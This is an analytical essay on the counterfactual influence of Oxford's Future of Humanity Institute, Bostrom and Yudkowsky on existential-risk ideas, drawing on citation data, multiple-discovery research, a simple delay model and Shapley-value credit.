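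Without Bostrom, the Singularity Institute would have kept making both claims about AI, one about its goals and the other about its means. Shulman wrote a paper for the institute in 2010 on Omohundro's drives and catastrophic risk, and Yudkowsky's posts already covered most of the argument about goals. People would probably now use the terms "basic AI drives" and "space of possible minds" instead of Bostrom's. Critics would have had more trouble responding to the case, because it would have been scattered across blog posts and conference papers that did not clearly separate the two claims.

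Without Yudkowsky, Bostrom would have lacked his earliest example and much of the early analysis of how a goal can go wrong. But he had been writing about superintelligence since 1998, and a philosopher who knew Hume's view that reason alone cannot set goals was well placed to notice that it also applies to machines. The institute made the smallest difference to the origin of either idea. It mainly affected the timing of the 2012 paper. Bostrom was then writing *Superintelligence* at the institute, which had just hired Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey to study AI safety. Armstrong soon published a longer defence of the orthogonality thesis.

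## What the Oxford setting added

Most of the ideas described so far began before the institute or outside it. Oxford could still have mattered by paying people to develop them, giving other scholars something to cite, bringing researchers together, or getting governments to consider the ideas. The evidence for these effects varies a good deal, and in some ways Oxford hindered the ideas.

### Paid time and colleagues

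FHI's researchers had no teaching duties, and Ough reports that the pressure on them to publish in journals eased over time. Sandberg counts 40 journal papers, 43 other articles and book chapters, and five books between November 2005 and July 2007, when the staff was tiny. He concedes that a fair amount of this work may have served the grants more than the institute's own interests.

The value of colleagues is easiest to see in work that needed several kinds of training. In 2008, before physicists switched on the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva, some people feared that it would destroy the Earth, while official reports said that the risk was negligible. Ord, Sandberg and Rafaela Hillerbrand responded with a paper on what such reports can prove. Suppose a report puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion, but one in a thousand such reports contains a serious error, and the true chance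 in those cases is one in 10,000. Errors then contribute a risk of one in ten million, a hundred times the official figure. Bostrom relied on the same point in 2019 when he discussed inventions with hidden physical dangers.

Another joint paper, by Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom in 2010, introduced the "anthropic shadow". Humans could not find a catastrophe that had recently wiped out their ancestors in any record, so the record may make such events look rarer than they are. But Ćirković worked in Belgrade and had been writing with Bostrom since 2000, so this collaboration depended more on email than on employment at Oxford.

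The salaries also came with conditions. In the early years, Sandberg writes, staff felt strongly bound to produce papers that were "academically legible", and faculty members on appointment panels had to understand a candidate's work. From 2013 to 2016 the reinsurer Amlin paid the institute £0.9 million to study whether insurers who all use the same catastrophe models might fail together. Sandberg found the subject useful but not a natural fit.

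Later, when the money came with fewer conditions, the faculty's rules became the obstacle. After the funder and the university had both approved one small grant, it took 308 emails to get the money into FHI's account. FHI found it nearly impossible to hire senior researchers from disciplines other than philosophy. Its largest team, which worked on AI governance, left the university in 2021 to escape the restrictions and became the independent Centre for the Governance of AI. During the pandemic, a donor offered to pay to expand the forecasting project led by FHI researcher Jan Kulveit. According to Ough, the university would have found the grant too difficult to accept, partly because it would have paid outside software engineers, and the expansion never happened.

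FHI therefore had both money and freedom only from about 2015 to 2020. Of the five main papers, only "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" falls entirely within those years, but Bostrom had already written its central argument at Yale.

### Papers that others could cite

Academics can discuss an idea much more easily when it is in a journal, with a date, an author and a stable reference. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021) criticizes the field from within, as Carla Zoe Cremer was at FHI and Luke Kemp at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. It compares the citation counts of Bostrom's two papers on existential risk with those of a 2018 paper by Hin-Yan Liu and colleagues, one of the few to offer a different framework. Liu's group analysed dangers by hazard (what harms humanity), vulnerability (why the harm could succeed) and exposure (why humanity is in its path).

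| What was counted | Count | Source and date |
|---|---|---|
| Citations of Bostrom's 2002 and 2013 papers together | 1,046 | Google Scholar, 10 May 2021 |
| Citations of Liu and colleagues' 2018 paper | 24 | Google Scholar, 10 May 2021 |
| Citations of "Astronomical Waste" | 102 | Cambridge University Press, July 2024 |

Together, Bostrom's two papers had more than forty times as many citations as Liu's 2018 paper, but much of that gap is due to their age. By May 2021, they had been in print for a combined 27 years or so and had averaged about 38 citations per paper per year, compared with eight or nine for Liu's. The remaining gap is four- or fivefold, and Bostrom had become famous in the meantime. The count for "Astronomical Waste" comes from a different database, so it isn't comparable with the other two.

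Forum posts have no comparable citation counts because Google Scholar mainly indexes articles and books. The closest to a fair test is Pascal's mugging, which philosophers mostly took up from Bostrom's article rather than Yudkowsky's earlier post. Journal publication clearly helped an idea reach philosophers.

It is much less clear that publishing from Oxford helped the ideas spread. Bostrom's 2002 paper came out in a transhumanist journal while he was at Yale, and "Information Hazards" spread from an obscure journal and his own website. Citation counts also leave out programmers and donors who read forums but never write journal articles, and they include citations by critics such as Cremer and Kemp.

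Even in academia, the vocabulary did not spread far. In *Calamity Theory*, Schuster and Woods found only a little over 100 results for "existential risk" in JSTOR, a large archive of journals in the humanities and social sciences, against 66,809 for "human extinction". The second figure probably includes articles that contain the two words separately, since it is half the total for "extinction" alone. Still, about a hundred results is few for a term nearly twenty years old.

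Bostrom could have published in journals from any university post. Oxford probably helped Yudkowsky most with academic publishing, since he had no degree. He got into academic print through Bostrom, who published two of his chapters in an edited book in 2008 and later wrote a chapter with him on the ethics of AI.

### The 2008 conference and the book

That edited book was *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which Bostrom and Ćirković compiled for Oxford University Press. Its chapters cover asteroid impacts, nuclear war, totalitarianism and advanced nanotechnology, among other threats. In the same year FHI held a conference with the same title and several smaller workshops, with AI as one of several topics. In an informal survey at one workshop, participants estimated the likelihood of various disasters, and their median estimate for human extinction before 2100 was 19%. The sample was small and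 self-selected, but people quoted the figure for years because there were few other estimates.

Sandberg calls the conference an important milestone in building an academic community, which seems right. Specialists in asteroids, pandemics and nuclear weapons already had their own meetings and little reason to attend one another's. The Singularity Institute had held summits since 2006, but these were about AI and drew mostly technologists. Ough writes that FHI was the only institute of its kind in the world when it began, and no other university seems to have tried by then to bring all these specialists together.

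The book depended less on the institute. Yudkowsky had drafted a chapter by August 2006, when FHI was less than a year old, and Ćirković, one of the two editors, never worked in Oxford. Without the institute, Bostrom and Ćirković would very likely have edited a similar book, perhaps with fewer contributors and a smaller publisher.

FHI's later meetings concentrated on AI. Demis Hassabis, who had just co-founded the AI company DeepMind, spoke at one in January 2011, where Bostrom also circulated an early manuscript of *Superintelligence*. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gave the main lecture at another in 2013. By 2015 other groups were organizing the most influential events. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, held conferences in Puerto Rico that year and at Asilomar in 2017, which FHI attended as a guest. FHI had therefore led in organizing such meetings for about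 seven years.

### A hearing from governments

In October 2015 Bostrom spoke at the United Nations about the dangers of future technology. Sandberg writes that Bostrom was invited to address the 70th General Assembly, while Ough calls the event a committee briefing. Sandberg also names eight staff members who presented to the UK Parliament.

*AI*, a case study that the University of Oxford submitted to Britain's 2021 assessment of research, gives details of two of those appearances. Owen Cotton-Barratt, an FHI mathematician, gave evidence to a House of Commons committee in March 2016, and the committee recommended a standing commission on AI. In October 2017 Bostrom testified to a House of Lords committee, which later recommended more funding for doctoral places in AI and asked that applicants for research grants show awareness of how their work might be misused.

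Universities receive public money partly for demonstrating this kind of impact, so the university had an incentive to make the link between evidence and recommendation look strong in its case study. Both committees heard from many witnesses, and their recommendations are general ones about AI that don't require the concept of existential risk or any of the other four concepts.

Ord took the concept of existential risk to the United Nations, writing a contribution on it for the 2020 Human Development Report and advising the Secretary-General's office on risks to future generations. Boris Johnson, then prime minister, quoted *The Precipice* in his 2021 speech to the General Assembly. The speech was about climate change, which Ord considers a far smaller existential risk than AI, so the book probably influenced its wording and sense of urgency more than its policy.

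Bostrom's concept could have reached officials in other ways. Martin Rees sat in the House of Lords from 2005, was president of the Royal Society until 2010 and had written a popular book on the subject. He did not need FHI to be heard, though he would have been less likely to use its vocabulary without it. *Superintelligence* also gave Bostrom access to officials in its own right. The University of Oxford says it sold more than 250,000 copies, and a bestseller by a philosopher at another good university might have done nearly as well.

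The most important access may have been to donors. In a statement for the same case study, Open Philanthropy said that Bostrom's work on astronomical waste had been an important factor in its early engagement with arguments about the long-run future, to which it was by then devoting half its funding. Open Philanthropy was FHI's largest funder and so not neutral, but its account of its own motives is still some evidence. However, Bostrom wrote the paper it credited before FHI existed.

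### Other academic homes

Work published elsewhere gives some idea of what academics might have done without the institute. Jason Matheny, an American public health researcher, published "Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction" in the journal *Risk Analysis* in 2007. He estimated how cost-effective it would be to prevent an asteroid impact that killed everyone, counting the future lives saved. Cremer and Kemp credit him with a low estimate of 10¹⁶ future people if humanity never leaves Earth. His paper was not fully independent of the institute, since it built on Bostrom's work and Sandberg lists Matheny as an FHI alumnus. It suggests only that the subject could enter a respectable risk journal without an Oxford philosopher as author.

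The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a small American think tank that Seth Baum and Tony Barrett founded in 2011, has the best claim to organizational independence because it belongs to no university and did not grow out of FHI. But its researchers knew FHI's, and Baum led a paper on the long-term trajectories of civilization that came out of Sandberg's stay in Gothenburg in 2017 and was co-authored by Armstrong and Hanson, among others. Baum told Ough that the idea of a single AI breaking out and taking over the world now looked outdated, because development seemed to be heading towards many systems. He still thought FHI's research compared well with what famous commentators such as Stephen Hawking and Steven Pinker had said about humanity's future.

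Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk depended partly on FHI. Rees founded it in 2012 with the philosopher Huw Price and the software entrepreneur Jaan Tallinn, and none of them needed Oxford's money or permission. But its name used Bostrom's term, and Sandberg says that Ó hÉigeartaigh, FHI's administrator, was instrumental in setting it up. Without FHI, Rees would probably still have lent his name to a similar centre, though it might have started a few years later and had "catastrophic" rather than "existential" in its title.

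The Global Priorities Institute was the least independent of the four cases. It opened in 2018 in the same Oxford faculty as FHI and employed William MacAskill, who had started the effective altruism movement with Ord. Open Philanthropy paid for much of its work too, including through two grants totalling about £2.4 million. But its researchers wrote for philosophy and economics journals, and they often disagreed with FHI. David Thorstad made his objection to astronomical waste there. Teruji Thomas argued in a paper for the institute that the anthropic shadow does not distort estimates of risk, and Hilary Greaves examined rival definitions of existential catastrophe.

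### Did one school narrow the field?

Cremer and Kemp's main charge is that the field's most influential school did harm by crowding out other ways of thinking. They call this school the "techno-utopian approach" and identify three beliefs behind it: transhumanism; total utilitarianism, the view that people should maximize total well-being, which favours creating as many happy lives as possible; and strong longtermism, the view that in some situations people ought to choose whatever is expected to be best for the very long-run future.

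Cremer and Kemp object that a field concerned with everybody's survival rests on values that few people hold. They do not claim to refute these beliefs. In one survey, only 23.6% of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the broader family that includes utilitarianism. In a 2007 survey of the World Transhumanist Association, 90% of the 760 respondents were men. The field's definitions build in those values. If humanity lived fairly and sustainably for a billion years without much new technology, Bostrom's 2013 classification would count this as an existential catastrophe, in the same broad category as extinction in a nuclear war.

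In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp propose studying how extinction or collapse might happen separately from the ethics of why it would matter, and leaving more of the decisions about acceptable risk to democratic deliberation. Cremer wrote in a forum post of the same name that they had lost friends, collaborators and mentors in arguments over whether to publish. Some of these arguments were about whether funders would turn against them or their institutions. This is one side's account, but both centres depended on a small number of donors with similar views, so the fear was reasonable whether or not any donor would have turned against them.

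Defenders can reply that this may be harmless specialization, since a few dozen people with unusual values work on the far future while other outlooks dominate almost every other field. That reply is fair for research but weaker for policy, because governments that adopt the field's advice apply it to everybody. Defenders can also point out that placing two outcomes in one category does not make them equally bad. Bostrom's definition requires a drastic loss of *desirable* development, and people who value a stable, modest civilization can argue that it involves no such loss.

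Beard and Torres's history of the field complicates the charge further, because it describes a field that widened over time. The first wave was transhumanist and techno-utopian, the second was longtermist and tied to effective altruism, and the third grew out of contact with disaster studies, environmental science and public policy. Cremer and Kemp would answer that the later approaches had far fewer readers, judging by citation counts, and that even the alternative frameworks do not offer a new definition of existential risk.

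Two of the three papers that the critique cites as the clearest statements of the approach date from 2002 and 2003. If the field is narrow, the narrowness therefore began with Bostrom, and FHI amplified it by adding the 2013 paper, two successful books, jobs and donors. FHI also employed Cremer, who co-wrote the critique while she was there. She later told Ough that much of the institute's research was poor and perhaps harmful, because it treated AI, pandemics and climate change as separate risks instead of looking at the institutions that produce them all. FHI usually answered that studying those institutions was legitimate but that a small institute could not expect quick results from it.

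### The concepts that might have come instead

Other researchers were developing ideas about global danger that owe little to Bostrom. In 2009 a group led by the Swedish environmental scientist Johan Rockström proposed "planetary boundaries", limits on processes such as climate change and species loss beyond which the Earth may no longer be safe for civilization. The idea became far better known among scientists and officials than anything on FHI's list. But it concerns the stability of the planet and doesn't cover AI, engineered pandemics or tyranny, so it could have only partly replaced the concept of existential risk.

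Liu and colleagues borrowed the terms hazard, vulnerability and exposure from research on natural disasters, where they were already standard. In 2018 Avin and colleagues, mostly at the Cambridge centre, sorted risks by which critical system is threatened, how the harm spreads worldwide and why people fail to prevent it. Their scheme encourages a planner to ask what would protect, say, the food supply from any threat. Bostrom's classes cannot help with that question because they sort outcomes by how much of the future is lost.

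Scholars of international relations came to the subject late. Hobson (2023), in *Existential security*, blames the field's roots in positivism and rationalism for its limited engagement with sociology and critical work on security. The article discusses Nathan Sears, a political scientist who in 2020 proposed "existential security" as a framework for protecting humanity's survival, alongside the older ideas of national and human security. Ord used the same term in *The Precipice* that year for a condition in which existential risk is low and stays low. Sears was responding to the literature on existential risk, so his framework might not have existed without it.

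Without FHI, the study of global catastrophe would probably have leaned more towards environmental science and disaster research, and AI would have entered it later. The alternatives all appeared while FHI was open, so it did not prevent them, but it may have taken readers and money from them. Donors such as Tallinn and Open Philanthropy, though, were interested in AI and might not have paid for disaster research anyway.

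### Since the closure

Bostrom left Oxford when FHI closed, as Daily Nous' *The End of the Future of Humanity Institute* reported that week. Sandberg joined the new Mimir Center for Long Term Futures Research in Stockholm. Armstrong co-founded a company that is trying to build safe AI, and Drexler continued working on AI governance. By 2025, Ord and Fin Moorhouse had joined MacAskill at Forethought, a non-profit research group based in Oxford but outside the university. Dozens of former staff now work at AI companies, think tanks and government agencies. Within four months of closing FHI, Oxford announced a Human-Centered AI Lab in the same faculty. Ough says the lab promised "big-picture thinking" with an entirely new staff and much more attention to classical philosophy.

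When Ough's book appeared in 2025, he could still point to the Global Priorities Institute as a similar body that had survived the faculty's bureaucracy. The institute closed at the end of July that year. Its closing page lists recent work that still uses FHI's concepts, including a 2025 paper by the psychologists Lewis and colleagues on the psychology of unilateral decisions. Neither closure seems to have stopped the research, but together they ended Oxford's position as the place where philosophers could do this work within a university.

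New concepts are still appearing. In 2024 Bostrom published a paper on the "cosmic host", the possibility that powerful beings elsewhere have already settled norms that a new superintelligence ought to respect. In January 2025 Kulveit, who had left FHI in 2023, and five co-authors described "gradual disempowerment". They argued that as AI replaces human labour, people could lose control of the economy, culture and government little by little, even if no system rebels, because institutions would no longer need people and would stop serving them. This would be an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's definition, but it would come from the interaction of many systems, as Baum and Cremer had said the field should expect. Kulveit's group included academics in several countries and needed no common institute. But some of them had learned the subject at FHI or from its publications, so their paper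 cannot show that such concepts would have appeared without the institute.

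## How often ideas are found twice, and how much sooner these came

For a century, sociologists have collected cases of people independently making the same discovery or invention, partly to learn whether anyone is irreplaceable. In 1922 William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 such cases. According to Kelly (2010), they searched biographies, letters and notebooks for cases between 1420 and 1901. Five men claimed to have invented the steamboat, and at least six the electric railway. According to AcaWiki's summary, *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, Ogburn and Thomas concluded that an invention is inevitable once its preconditions are in place and does not depend on any one inventor.

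The sociologist Robert Merton went further in 1961, proposing that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples" (quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*), including those with only one known discoverer. For example, the chemist Henry Cavendish left many findings unpublished, and other people later rediscovered them. Merton also pointed to scientists' worry about priority, since people who race to publish evidently expect somebody else to make the same discovery. The historian John Hedley Brooke counts this among Merton's more plausible arguments.

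This hypothesis is hard to refute, because if a discovery has only one discoverer, one can always say that rivals stopped when they heard the news. But Merton (1963) wrote in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* that discoveries are inevitable only under "certain, still poorly identified, conditions". Historians know who solved a problem but rarely how many people tried. He warned that if funders support only one group, a discovery may become "anything but inevitable" for some time. He also thought that other people would eventually rediscover everything a genius had found, but that it would take many of them. That fits the guesses about a world without Bostrom, in which a student of Parfit's might have supplied one concept and a biosecurity researcher another.

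### What chance predicts

The psychologist Dean Simonton argued in the late 1970s that chance explains most of the pattern. Derek de Solla Price, a historian of science, had already offered a picture of how this could work. A thousand blindfolded men each reach for one of a thousand apples. About 37% of the apples get no hand, 37% get one, 18% get two and 8% get three or more. This is a Poisson distribution with a mean of one, and it comes close to the 264 multiples that Merton had examined:

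| Independent discoverers | Merton's cases | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 179 | 184 |
| Three | 51 | 61 |
| Four | 17 | 15 |
| Five | 6 | 3 |
| Six or more | 11 | Fewer than 1 |

The chance model gives less support to the view that discoveries are inevitable than the lists of repeated discoveries seem to. In the model, when one person finds an idea, there is a 63% chance that somebody else finds it too, so without that person the idea would be missed 37% of the time.

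The model also fails in the last row of the table. Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, found the same excess of very popular discoveries in four collections, including Merton's and Simonton's list of 1,434 multiples. For their own collection, they took 12,564 influential papers that had displaced the work they cited most, meaning that later authors tended to cite the new paper without the old one. They counted as multiples any papers that displaced the same predecessor. For example, James Watson and Francis Crick's paper on DNA and the one by Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling both displaced an incorrect model by Linus Pauling and Robert Corey.

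Li and colleagues conclude that Merton's mathematics was wrong but breakthroughs are still inevitable. The second conclusion does not follow. An excess of discoveries with six or more discoverers suggests that the number of people looking for an idea varies greatly, so some ideas may have had hardly anyone else looking for them. Two papers can also improve on the same predecessor without containing the same idea.

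### Starting from all papers instead of famous ones

A list of ideas that were found twice cannot show how often this happens. *How common is independent discovery?*, by the economist Matt Clancy, collects studies that start from a whole field. In Warren Hagstrom's 1966 survey of 1,947 scientists and mathematicians, 63% said somebody had beaten them to a result at least once, but only 1.2% said it had already happened to their current project. If those projects were half finished on average, the risk over a whole project was about 2.5%. Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein used a database to which biologists confidentially submit protein structures before publication, and found that more than one team had worked out 2.9% of them. The figure for patents is far lower: from 1998 to 2014 the US patent office decided 1,329 disputes over who had invented something first, equal to 0.02% of the roughly 6.3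 million successful applications.

Clancy then asks what would happen if a researcher dropped an idea. If somebody else has a 2–3% chance of publishing it each year, the chance that nobody does so within twenty years is 54–67%. But important problems attract more people. The most popular group of related proteins received almost fifty times as many submissions as the median group. If the annual chance is 10%, the chance that nobody publishes the idea within twenty years falls to 12%. Clancy concludes that the ideas most likely to be lost are those whose importance becomes clear only afterwards.

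The engineer Brian Potter got a much higher figure in *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* (2025). He examined about 190 major inventions from 1800 to 1970 and found other plausible efforts for 105 of them, and more than one success or near-success for 72. His list includes some inventions whose importance people recognized only later, and he took this as weak evidence against Clancy's worry. But the list contains only inventions that somebody eventually made, and Potter admits he often could not tell whether two inventors had worked independently.

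The Cold War came closer to an experiment, because it kept Soviet and American mathematicians partly apart for decades. George Borjas and Kirk Doran, whom Clancy cites, describe areas that flourished on one side and hardly existed on the other. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on one problem for twenty years and had asked everyone in America who might know the answer. Soviet mathematicians had worked extensively on similar problems. America had thousands of mathematicians, far more than the number of people working on human extinction in 2002.

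Simultaneous discoveries also look rarer when researchers talk to one another. *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) searched 483,809 pairs of papers from a leading AI conference for them. Filtering left 162 candidates, only four of them on the same topic, and the rate was about ten times lower than in physics. One likely reason is that AI researchers post drafts online immediately. Someone about to publish the same idea reads the draft, cites it and writes a follow-up instead. The transhumanists' mailing lists probably had the same effect, so a shortage of independent versions of Bostrom's ideas among transhumanists is weak evidence of how many could have found those ideas alone.

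### After a leading scientist dies

In "Superstar Extinction" (2010), the economists Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Jialan Wang followed the co-authors of 112 eminent life scientists who had died early and unexpectedly. The co-authors' output, adjusted for quality, fell by 5–8% and did not recover. The loss depended more on how close their research topics were to the dead scientist's than on whether they had worked in the same place. If that applies here, losing Bostrom's ideas would have hurt his collaborators more than losing the offices in Oxford.

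In "Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?" (2019), Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin compared the fields of 452 star scientists who died while still active with those of similar stars who lived. After a star's death, the star's collaborators published less in the field. People who had never worked with the star published about 8% more, and an unusually large share of their papers became highly cited. These newcomers drew on different earlier work, and they seem to have been reluctant to enter the field while the star was alive.

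This gives some support to the complaint that a dominant school kept other approaches out of the study of existential risk. It is weaker evidence about the five concepts, because the life sciences have thousands of laboratories and public funding, so outsiders were ready to move in. These stars also died after their fields existed, whereas without Bostrom someone else would have had to start the field. And newcomers who take a field in a different direction might not find what its leader would have found.

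### Why concepts are harder to count

A protein has the same structure whoever determines it, so it is fairly easy to tell when two teams have found the same thing. This is harder with concepts, because a concept is partly a choice about what to group together. Someone had to choose to classify both extinction and permanent tyranny as existential risks, and both bomb designs and football scores as information hazards. Haldane and Asimov count as independent discoverers of existential risk if the concept means "ways humanity might end or never recover", but not if it means "permanent loss of potential".

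The same problem arises in mathematics. *Convergent Discovery of Critical Phenomena Mathematics Across Disciplines* (2026) surveys fields that arrived at similar mathematics for abrupt changes, such as the point at which traffic jams. Between six and twelve of them count as convergent discoveries, depending on how strictly one defines independence. Historians at a 2025 workshop announced by the Deutsches Museum set out to define precisely how similar two inventions must be to count as a multiple, partly because earlier writers had made such claims without justification.

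Two other differences make the published rates less useful here. Hagstrom surveyed scientists in four large disciplines, while FHI started with three researchers and few people elsewhere worked on its subject. And ideas that nobody found leave no record, so every collection of discoveries overstates how reliably people find ideas. Rediscovery can also take decades. *Re-inventing Willis* traces a mathematical model of growth from 1925 to its rediscovery in 1949 and again in 1999, which a search for matching discoveries in the same year would have missed.

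### A model of the delay

A simple model helps to turn such evidence into years. It is an illustration, and the rates in it are assumptions. Suppose that if Bostrom or FHI had not produced an idea, other people would have reached it at a rate *r* per year. In a short time *dt*, the chance that somebody does so is *r dt*. The chance that nobody has done so after *T* years is e^(−*rT*), so the chance that the idea has arrived is

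1 − e^(−*rT*).

The average delay is 1/*r*. FHI existed for about 19 years, and the last column of the table gives the average number of those years that the world would have spent without the idea, (1 − e^(−*rT*))/*r*.

| Rate *r* per year | Average delay | Chance of arrival within 19 years | Years without the idea, out of 19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3.3 years | 99.7% | 3.3 |
| 0.1 | 10 years | 85% | 8.5 |
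| 0.05 | 20 years | 61% | 12.3 |
| 0.02 | 50 years | 32% | 15.8 |

Even at a rate of 0.1, when the idea would very probably have arrived before the institute closed, people would have gone without it for almost half of FHI's lifetime. The guess that somebody would have found the unilateralist's curse within five to ten years implies a rate between 0.1 and 0.2. FHI closed eight years after the journal published that paper, so at a rate of 0.1 there is only a 55% chance that somebody else would have found the curse by then.

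The two comparisons need different rates. Without the institute, Bostrom might still have had the idea, so his rate is added to everyone else's. Suppose he would have reached an idea at a rate of 0.3 per year in another post, and everyone else together at 0.05. The average delay is then just under three years without the institute, at a combined rate of 0.35, and twenty years without Bostrom, at a rate of 0.05.

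Evidence that several unconnected people were working on the same problem should raise the estimate of *r*, as should a practical need that many people could see in advance. Near misses count for more when the writer had not read Bostrom. A long period in which the component ideas were available but nobody combined them should lower the estimate. For existential risk, that period lasted from Parfit's book of 1984 to Bostrom's paper of 2002. If *r* were 0.1 a year, there would be about a 17% chance of eighteen years passing without the concept appearing, and if it were 0.02, about a 70% chance. Someone who had thought the two rates equally likely should now favour the lower one by about four to one, unless there was an earlier version that nobody noticed.

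The absence of a second discovery after Bostrom published tells us almost nothing, because anyone who might have made it could read him instead.

The rate may also have changed. If it was 0.02 for the first ten years and then rose to 0.2 as AI and gene editing advanced, the chance of arrival within 19 years would be 86%, almost the same as with a steady 0.1. But on average people would have spent about twelve and a half of those years without the idea instead of eight and a half. A high chance of arrival can therefore be most misleading for concepts that new technology would eventually have made obvious, since they would have come too late to prepare anybody.

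### Dividing the credit

Counterfactual credit gives strange answers when two groups are involved. Suppose a Cambridge group and an Oxford group would each have produced an idea without the other. Removing either group changes nothing, so each gets zero credit, even though the idea would not exist if both were removed. If the idea instead needs both groups, it would not exist without either one, so each gets all the credit and the total is twice the value of the idea.

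The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a different way to divide credit in 1953. A contributor's Shapley value is the average value they add on arrival, taken over every order in which the contributors could arrive one at a time. If either of two groups would have been enough alone, the first to arrive adds everything and the second adds nothing. If both are needed, the first adds nothing and the second adds everything. In both cases, each group averages half the value.

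The method also works with more contributors and with delays. Suppose an idea needs Bostrom and a university post, and Oxford or another university would have served equally well. Bostrom supplies the missing piece in the four of six possible orders where he arrives after at least one university. In the other two, the first university to arrive supplies it. In the last row of the table, the credit is the number of years by which an idea comes sooner.

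| Case | Counterfactual credit | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| Either of two groups is enough | 0 and 0 | ½ and ½ |
| Both groups are needed | 1 and 1 | ½ and ½ |
| Bostrom and either of two universities | Bostrom 1, universities 0 each | Bostrom ⅔, universities ⅙ each |
| Group A alone saves 10 years, group B alone 6, both together 10 | A 4, B 0 | A 7, B 3 |

Shapley values always add up to the total, but counterfactual credits often don't. Nuño Sempere, a forecaster, argued in a 2019 post on the EA Forum that effective altruists should prefer Shapley values for reasons like this. But the result depends on which groups are counted. If a third group could also have produced the idea alone, each share falls from a half to a third. If Oxford's group counts as two teams, its combined share rises. The calculation also requires estimating what each combination of groups would have achieved,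 including combinations that never existed.

Shapley values can also mislead a donor. They give each group half the credit both when one group is redundant and when both are essential, but cutting one group's funding would lose nothing in the first case and everything in the second. Counterfactual credit correctly measures that loss. It is less suited to assigning praise, or to cases where two donors each withdraw because they expect the other to pay.

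The zero in the first row also assumes that each group was certain to produce the idea. If each has an independent 70% chance, one group gives a 70% chance and two give 91%. Each group's counterfactual credit is then 21 percentage points, and its Shapley value is 45.5. Merton similarly called the old argument that all but one of the people behind a multiple discovery are superfluous "logically air-tight and sociologically false". A discovery can go unnoticed, and a second one gives people another chance to hear of it, as Bostrom's paper did for Pascal's mugging.

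### Histories without Bostrom or Yudkowsky

A few users of the rationalist forums have imagined a world without these people. They were mainly debating whether early warnings had sped up AI development, so they say little about the concepts. In the most detailed story, Yudkowsky never talks to Bostrom or to the founders of the leading AI companies, and DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic never exist. Cloud providers sell language models as dull office software, and engineers treat each failure as a fault to patch. Large models arrive years late but then improve very fast because chips kept improving. By 2028 people treat safety as urgent, but it is probably too late.

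The writer says the story is not evidence. The story also removes many things at once, including the worries of the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, so it can't show what would have changed without Yudkowsky or Bostrom alone.

Another user guessed that, at least up to 2025, a world without Yudkowsky, Bostrom or any direct replacement would look much like the real one, because the Turing test, films about robot takeovers and forecasts of intelligent machines were already familiar. The user thought AI would perhaps be six months to a year behind, and fewer people would think about catastrophe or work on preventing it. The guess about AI is plausible, since large companies and many engineers were working on it. But the guess assumes there is no replacement, so it leaves open how soon one would have appeared.

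An older exchange about MIRI shows that estimates of its impact depend heavily on what people count as impact. One participant would have called its work valuable if it led somebody like Bill Gates to take up AI safety a couple of years sooner. The other wanted to know how much it had lowered the risk of existential catastrophe, and thought it had done so somewhat, but by less than 10%. In the delay model, a couple of years corresponds to a rate of about 0.5. That is far higher than the eighteen-year gap suggests for the concept of existential risk, because a donor only has to hear an argument from somebody, while the argument itself has to be thought up.
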